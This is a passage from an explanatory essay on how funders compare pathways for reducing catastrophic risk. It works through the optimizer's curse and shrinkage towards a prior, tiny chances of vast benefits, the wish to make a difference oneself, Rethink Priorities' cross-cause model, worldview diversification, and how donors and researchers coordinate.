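One common error is to choose work because its results are easy to see. Suppose $1 million would either buy 50,000 masks or pay lawyers to help a government write a law on laboratory safety. The donor can count the masks delivered, but that count is a poor measure of how much safer anyone is. She may never learn whether the lawyers changed any of the law's wording, yet paying them could still be the better use of the money if it had a decent chance of removing a lot of risk.

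Visible results have some value because a donor who can see that a project is failing can stop funding it, whereas a useless project with invisible results may go on for years. She should treat visible results as a reason to trust an estimate more, but not count them as part of the good a project does.

People can also favour their own field without any self-interest. Suppose projects in every field do between 2 and 20 units of good, with an average of 8. A pandemic specialist knows of a project in her field that would do 20. She knows nuclear policy only from outside, so she assumes a project there would do the average of 8 and concludes that pandemic work is more than twice as good. A nuclear specialist reasoning the same way would reach the opposite conclusion. Each could correct the error by asking the other for the best project they know.

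The pandemic specialist may still be right to fund her project, particularly if other donors haven't heard of it, but she is wrong about how the two fields compare.

### The optimizer's curse

Ranking projects can mislead even someone whose estimates are right on average. If she estimates the leverage of many projects and picks the one with the highest estimate, she will tend to pick one she has overestimated. Smith and Winkler named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

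In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are equally good, and the error in the analyst's estimate of each has a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates will be too high by 0.85 on average. The problem shrinks when the options really differ, because errors are then less likely to determine which one ranks first. If each option is better than the next by one standard deviation, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates her choice by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave 0.22 for this case because of a mistake in the simulation, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.

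*The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that the curse doesn't necessarily lead to bad decisions. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet, and the analyst only has to expect less from it than the estimate suggests. The choice can go wrong when some estimates are much noisier than others.

Suppose every project on two pathways would do 10 units of good. The funder's estimates have a typical error of 2 on the well-studied pathway and 8 on the poorly studied one. If she looks at one project on each, the poorly studied pathway looks better only half the time, because a large error is as likely to lower an estimate as to raise it. If she looks at five on each and chooses the project with the highest estimate, it will be on the poorly studied pathway about 90% of the time. A minimum standard has a similar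 effect. If she requires an estimate of at least 14, about 31% of projects on the poorly studied pathway will pass, compared with 2% of those on the well-studied one.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards a prior, meaning what the analyst would have expected before studying the project:

adjusted estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior

w = 1 ÷ (1 + (typical error ÷ spread of true values)²)

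Suppose the funder expects 10 units of good, with a spread of 4, based on her experience of similar projects. The weight w is then 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5²) = 0.8 for the well-studied pathway and 1 ÷ (1 + 2²) = 0.2 for the poorly studied one. An estimate of 20 for the poorly studied pathway shrinks to 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 10 = 12. An estimate of 13 for the well-studied pathway shrinks only to 12.4, so that pathway now ranks higher.

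| | Well-studied pathway | Poorly studied pathway |
|---|---|---|
| True value of every project | 10 | 10 |
| Typical error | 2 | 8 |
| Average of the highest of five estimates | 12.3 | 19.3 |
| Chance of having the highest estimate overall | 10% | 90% |
| Average of the highest after shrinking | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| Chance of having the highest after shrinking | 50% | 50% |

After the correction, each pathway comes first half the time, as it should when neither is better. The highest figures are still slightly too high, because the funder assumed real differences between projects and here there are none. The result also depends on her guess about how large those differences are. If she had assumed a spread of 8 instead of 4, the poorly studied pathway would still have come first about 80% of the time.

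Noise in the estimates does more damage when some projects really are better than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal simulated a choice between 30 charities, half of which had estimates with errors four times as large as the rest. The two groups were equally good on average. Choosing the highest estimate led to a charity from the noisier group 93% of the time, and this was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the noisier group saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the highest estimate, because the careful estimates were better at identifying good charities. Giving the careful estimates a weight of 0.8 and the noisier ones 0.2 led to the right group 75% of the time, up from about 30%.

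Unlike a simulation's author, a funder comparing pathways has to guess how large the errors in her estimates are. She should trust a high estimate more if she thinks leverage varies enormously between pathways than if she thinks it varies little. Errors that affect every estimate in the same way hardly change the ranking, so they need less correction. She also has to avoid correcting an estimate that has already been corrected. For example, titotal reports that GiveWell already multiplies one result about treating children for worms by 0.13, because the result comes almost entirely from follow-ups to a single experiment.

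Since she can't calculate the weights exactly, she could check how far she would have to shrink the leading estimate before another pathway overtook it. A lead of 1.5 to 1 that depends on weak evidence shouldn't count for much. A lead of 50 to 1 might remain even after a large correction, but it could also be the result of an error in the reasoning.

### Tiny chances of vast benefits

Even an accurate estimate may describe a tiny chance of doing an enormous amount of good. Some people think such chances shouldn't decide where money goes.

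That objection is different from saying that catastrophe is improbable. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) illustrate the difference in *On the desire to make a difference* with the case of Evie, who can spend $1,000 on preventing extinction or on health care in poor countries. They suppose that her money has perhaps a one in a trillion trillion chance of determining whether humanity survives. The chance of extinction may be far higher than this chance that she makes a difference.

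Even on the generous figures for pathway B, where the danger has a 1 in 25 chance of causing a catastrophe, the funder's $10 million has only about a 1 in 7,100 chance of preventing it, and $1,000 has about a 1 in 71 million chance. Someone can accept all three figures and still refuse to give the $1,000 because its chance of helping is so small. That objection is different from thinking that forecasts of AI risk are too unreliable to guide policy, which would be a reason to dispute figures like the 1 in 25.

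The objection has some merit, because expected value treats half the chance of twice the benefit as equally good. In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk about research at the think tank Rethink Priorities, Clatterbuck (2024) explains that anyone can keep halving the chance and doubling the benefit indefinitely. A one in 10³⁰ chance of saving 10⁴⁰ lives ranks above saving a billion people for certain, because it saves 10 billion in expectation. A swindler could then take all of a donor's money by promising a large enough reward.

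One response is to ignore any chance below some threshold, say one in a million, but this can lead a group to pass up a much larger chance that its members have together. Suppose 200,000 people could each give $1,000 to work on pathway B. Together they would double its budget and have a 1 in 500 chance of preventing the catastrophe, but if each ignored their own tiny chance, nobody would give. Greaves and colleagues note that ignoring tiny chances of making a difference causes much the same problems as being averse to the risk of making no difference.

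A threshold therefore makes more sense for chances that stay tiny no matter how many people contribute, such as the chance that the swindler is telling the truth. Much of the case for preventing catastrophes doesn't depend on chances that small. Shulman and Thornley's package, for example, would lower the risk by at least 1 in 1,000.

The size of the benefit is also disputed. Grilo (2024), in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, criticises calculations that multiply a small cut in extinction risk by the value of an immense future. With his illustrative inputs, such a calculation gives about 3 × 10³⁹ lives saved per dollar. He objects that preventing near-term extinction may mostly lead to futures that are only slightly better, such as one in which the last person dies in 2050 instead of 2049.

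A reader, finm, replied with the example of a healthy 22-year-old on a desert island whose only hope is a dangerous week on a raft. If she survives the week, she will probably live for decades. Cotton-Barratt agreed that preventing a death in even a very short period can add a lot to life expectancy, unless it only delays the death by moments. The comparison works if humanity's present danger is temporary, but if the danger will last, Grilo is closer to the truth, for much the same reason that Thorstad finds less value in reducing risk when later centuries are dangerous too.

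### Wanting to make the difference oneself

People who turn down a long shot often say that they dislike risk, but Greaves and colleagues ask which risk they mean. If Evie spends her money on health care, she is more likely to achieve something, but she doesn't make extinction any less likely. She avoids the risk of wasting her money. Someone who mainly wanted to avoid terrible outcomes for the world might well spend the money on preventing extinction instead.

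They argue that wanting to avoid wasting one's own effort can conflict with wanting the world to go well. Suppose that if a donor does nothing, the world will be worth 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. One grant would add 10 either way, making the world worth 20 on heads and 10 on tails. Another would add nothing on heads and 21 on tails, making it worth 10 or 21. The second grant is better for the world because it gives equal chances of 10 and 21, rather than of 10 and 20. But a donor who hates the thought of adding nothing may choose the first.

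The conflict is clearer when several people choose. In an example modelled on one by Greaves and colleagues, two funders each choose between a safe grant and a risky one. A safe grant lowers the risk of a pandemic by 0.008 percentage points. Each funder's risky grant would pay for a different vaccine design, and exactly one of the two designs will work. Funding that design lowers the risk by 0.02 percentage points, and funding the other has no effect.

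| Choice | Chance that a given funder achieves nothing | Fall in risk per funder, on average | Total fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose the safe grant | 0% | 0.008 points | 0.016 points |
| Both choose the risky grant | 50% | 0.01 points | 0.02 points |

If each funder wants to be sure of making a difference, both choose the safe grant, even though they could have known in advance that the risky grants would together remove more risk. Greaves and colleagues claim that this wish to make a difference is not pure concern for others. They don't say the wish is wrong, and it may be part of what makes a life meaningful.

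A funder can have better reasons to prefer the safe grant than protecting her record. The estimate of 0.01 points for the risky grant is probably the less reliable one. If she shrank it halfway towards a prior of 0.005, it would fall to 0.0075, and the safe grant would be better for the world too.

She should also worry about projects that could increase the risk. Clatterbuck compares stockpiling protective equipment with collecting dangerous viruses to prepare vaccines. Collecting viruses might achieve much more, but the information could help somebody start a pandemic, and it is hard to see how protective equipment could. If she avoids virus collection for that reason, she is protecting other people, so Greaves and colleagues' argument doesn't count against her.

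### What Rethink Priorities' model computes

Rethink Priorities (2023) built a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model to show how much such comparisons depend on uncertain inputs. The model compares projects in global health and development, animal welfare and existential risk. The user chooses a range for each uncertain quantity, such as a project's cost or its chance of success. The program repeatedly picks a random value from each range and calculates the good done per dollar. It then reports the average result and how often the project helped, did harm or had no effect.

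One published study found that much of a project's expected value comes from unlikely combinations of extreme inputs, even for fairly simple short-term projects. For example, if 999 of 1,000 simulation runs gave a value of 1 and the last gave 10,000, the average would be about 11. That average would be correct if the inputs were correct, but almost all the runs would be far below it, and a slightly different guess about the rarest case could double it.

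Clatterbuck also describes a companion report by Laura Duffy, which counts benefits over only the next three generations. It finds that projects that reduce existential risk by less than about 1.5 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per $1 billion are roughly as cost-effective as distributing malaria bednets, while those that reduce it by many more can be 10 to 50 times as cost-effective. Researchers typically estimate that an effective project reduces the risk by 0.1 to 10 basis points per $1 billion, so their range includes both levels of cost-effectiveness.

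Shulman and Thornley's best guess for their package works out to about 0.125 basis points per $1 billion. Pathway B's invented figures work out to about 141 basis points per $1 billion, so they illustrate the arithmetic but are far too optimistic as a guide to what real spending achieves.

The chance of doing harm can matter as much as the size of the benefit. In one of Duffy's scenarios, a project has a 20% chance of affecting the risk at all. If it does, it has a 55% chance of lowering the risk and a 45% chance of raising it. Suppose a success would remove 10 basis points of risk and a failure would add 10. The expected reduction is 0.2 × (0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 10) = 0.2 basis points, a fiftieth of the reduction from a success. If a failure added only 5, the expected reduction would be 0.65 basis points.

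Assumptions about the distant future make an even larger difference. Clatterbuck reports that Arvo Muñoz Morán, another researcher at Rethink Priorities, compared a future in which risk and yearly value stay constant with one in which risk soon falls and value grows very rapidly. The second was worth 110 million times as much. Current evidence cannot settle which is closer to the truth.

Critics disagree about what is wrong with the cross-cause model. titotal found no discussion of the optimizer's curse in it, which is a serious gap in a tool that people may use to rank very uncertain projects. Grilo likes that the model counts no effects of existential risk work after 3023, but would prefer ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis. Other users complain that it takes the value of health projects as given and leaves out their long-term effects, such as faster economic growth. Clatterbuck presents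 it as a way to find out which assumptions matter. It does that well, but its output can't be more reliable than the guesses people enter.

### Reasons to divide the money

A funder who distrusts her estimates may want to spread her money over several pathways. Investors diversify to avoid ruin, but a charitable donor has less reason to diversify. In an example from Greaves and colleagues, Mustafa has $1,000 to give and thinks each of two charities has a 50% chance of doing no good. Splitting the money between them lowers his chance of achieving nothing to perhaps 25%, but if he expects one charity to do more good per dollar, splitting also reduces the good he can expect to do.

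Karnofsky took a similar view when he ran Open Philanthropy. In *Worldview Diversification*, he writes that the organisation aimed to be risk-neutral, because failing to do any good isn't as bad for a foundation as bankruptcy is for an investor. He still wanted a portfolio, but for reasons other than risk aversion.

One was diminishing returns, which matter much more to a large funder than to Mustafa. A version of the essay on the website of Good Ventures, a foundation that worked closely with Open Philanthropy, suggests that giving ten times as much to one cause might do only twice as much good.

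Another reason is the value of learning. Suppose the funder will have $50 million to give next year. A familiar pathway lowers the risk by 0.014 percentage points per $10 million. A new one has a 25% chance of lowering it by 0.05 points for the same money and a 75% chance of achieving nothing, so its average is only 0.0125. But a $1 million trial this year is well worth paying for if it would show whether the new pathway works. Taking that money from the familiar pathway gives up a reduction of 0.0014 points. If the new pathway works, moving next year's $50 million to it lowers the risk by 0.25 points instead of 0.07. A 25% chance of that improvement is worth 0.045 points, about 32 times the reduction given up for the trial.

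Few trials are that informative. A trial can show whether an air filter removes viruses, but it can hardly show whether a new treaty would prevent a war. Open Philanthropy also saw a benefit in having staff who knew many causes, because it could then move money quickly if its leaders changed their minds.

The third reason, disagreement over values, led to the policy of worldview diversification. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) starts from questions that evidence may never settle, such as how much a chicken's welfare matters compared with a human's. A worldview is a set of beliefs about facts and values that leads to its own priorities, and the policy is to put substantial resources behind each worldview that the funder finds highly plausible.

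Suppose a donor gives a 10% chance to a worldview on which a dollar does 1,000 units of good preventing extinction and 1 unit helping people today. She gives a 90% chance to another on which the same dollar does no good preventing extinction and 10 units helping people today. Weighted by these probabilities, a dollar does an average of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 units of good preventing extinction and 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.1 units helping people today. If she maximises the average, she spends everything on preventing extinction, because the worldview she thinks is probably wrong involves larger numbers. If she divides the money between the worldviews in proportion to their probabilities, she spends 10% on preventing extinction and 90% on helping people today.

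Karnofsky defends dividing the money by imagining people with different values who don't yet know which of them will control a large fortune. They would probably agree that whoever got it should spend some of it on the others' priorities. A newer statement, Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, adds that there may be no common scale for averaging some moral views. Coefficient Giving admits that this is controversial and that the policy does not do the most good by any single standard.

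Fixed shares could greatly reduce the good the money does. In the example, if the first worldview is correct, 90% of the money does a thousandth of the good it could have done. Fixed shares also don't adjust to the opportunities available in a given year. If one worldview's best opportunity comes this year and another's comes in ten years, supporters of both should be glad to trade part of their shares. The case for fixed shares is strongest when people disagree about values. If two people disagree only about how well a vaccine works, they should test it or average their estimates.

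Splitting money among several options doesn't remove the optimizer's curse. The second and third highest estimates on a list are also likely to be too high, so a funder who supports the top three still needs to lower all three estimates.

### One person's choice and everybody's

A ranking of pathways is based on what a typical extra dollar or worker would achieve, so it can mislead someone whose skills differ from the average. Suppose a year of an average researcher's work does 3 units of good on pathway A and 10 on pathway B. A researcher who has spent ten years on A is five times as productive as the average researcher there, but would be only half as productive as the average researcher on B. She would do 15 units of good a year on A and 5 on B.

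| | Pathway A | Pathway B |
|---|---|---|
| Average researcher | 3 | 10 |
| This researcher's productivity compared with the average | 5 times | 0.5 times |
| This researcher | 15 | 5 |

She does three times as much good on A as on B, although B ranks higher in general. Retraining until she was as good as the average researcher on B would raise her output there to only 10 units, compared with 15 on A. A is the better choice for her whenever her productivity relative to the average researcher is more than 3.3 times as high on A as on B. She may overrate her own field and her own talent, so she should leave a margin for error. She has one here, because if she were only half as good on A as she believes, she would still do 7.5 units of good there, compared with 5 on B.

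A community also has to consider what happens when many people follow the same advice. Suppose 100 donors each have $10 million. On the original figures for A and B, any one of them acting alone should choose B. If they all do, B's budget rises from $200 million to $1.2 billion, and an extra dollar then does 1.8 times as much good on A as on B.

| Division of the $1 billion | Spending on A | Spending on B | Fall in total risk |
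|---|---|---|---|
| All to A | $3 billion | $0.2 billion | 0.35 points |
| All to B | $2 billion | $1.2 billion | 0.52 points |
| $400 million to A and $600 million to B | $2.4 billion | $0.8 billion | 0.56 points |

The donors overshoot by $400 million and so achieve about 7% less risk reduction than they could have. They still do much better than if they had all chosen A. The shortfall would be larger if B could use only a few hundred million dollars before running out of people to hire.

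Donors could avoid the overshoot by publishing their plans and giving one at a time. The first 47 or so would choose B, and after that about three in four would choose A, which would keep A's budget at three times B's. If they had to decide at the same time, each could give 40% to A and 60% to B.

People are harder to allocate than dollars because their skills differ. Suppose pathways A and B each have one vacancy. Ana would do 6 units of good on A or 8 on B, and Ben would do 2 on A or 7 on B. Both would do more good on B, and Ana would be better than Ben at either job. But if Ana takes the job on B, Ben has to work on A, and together they do 10 units. If they swap, they do 13.
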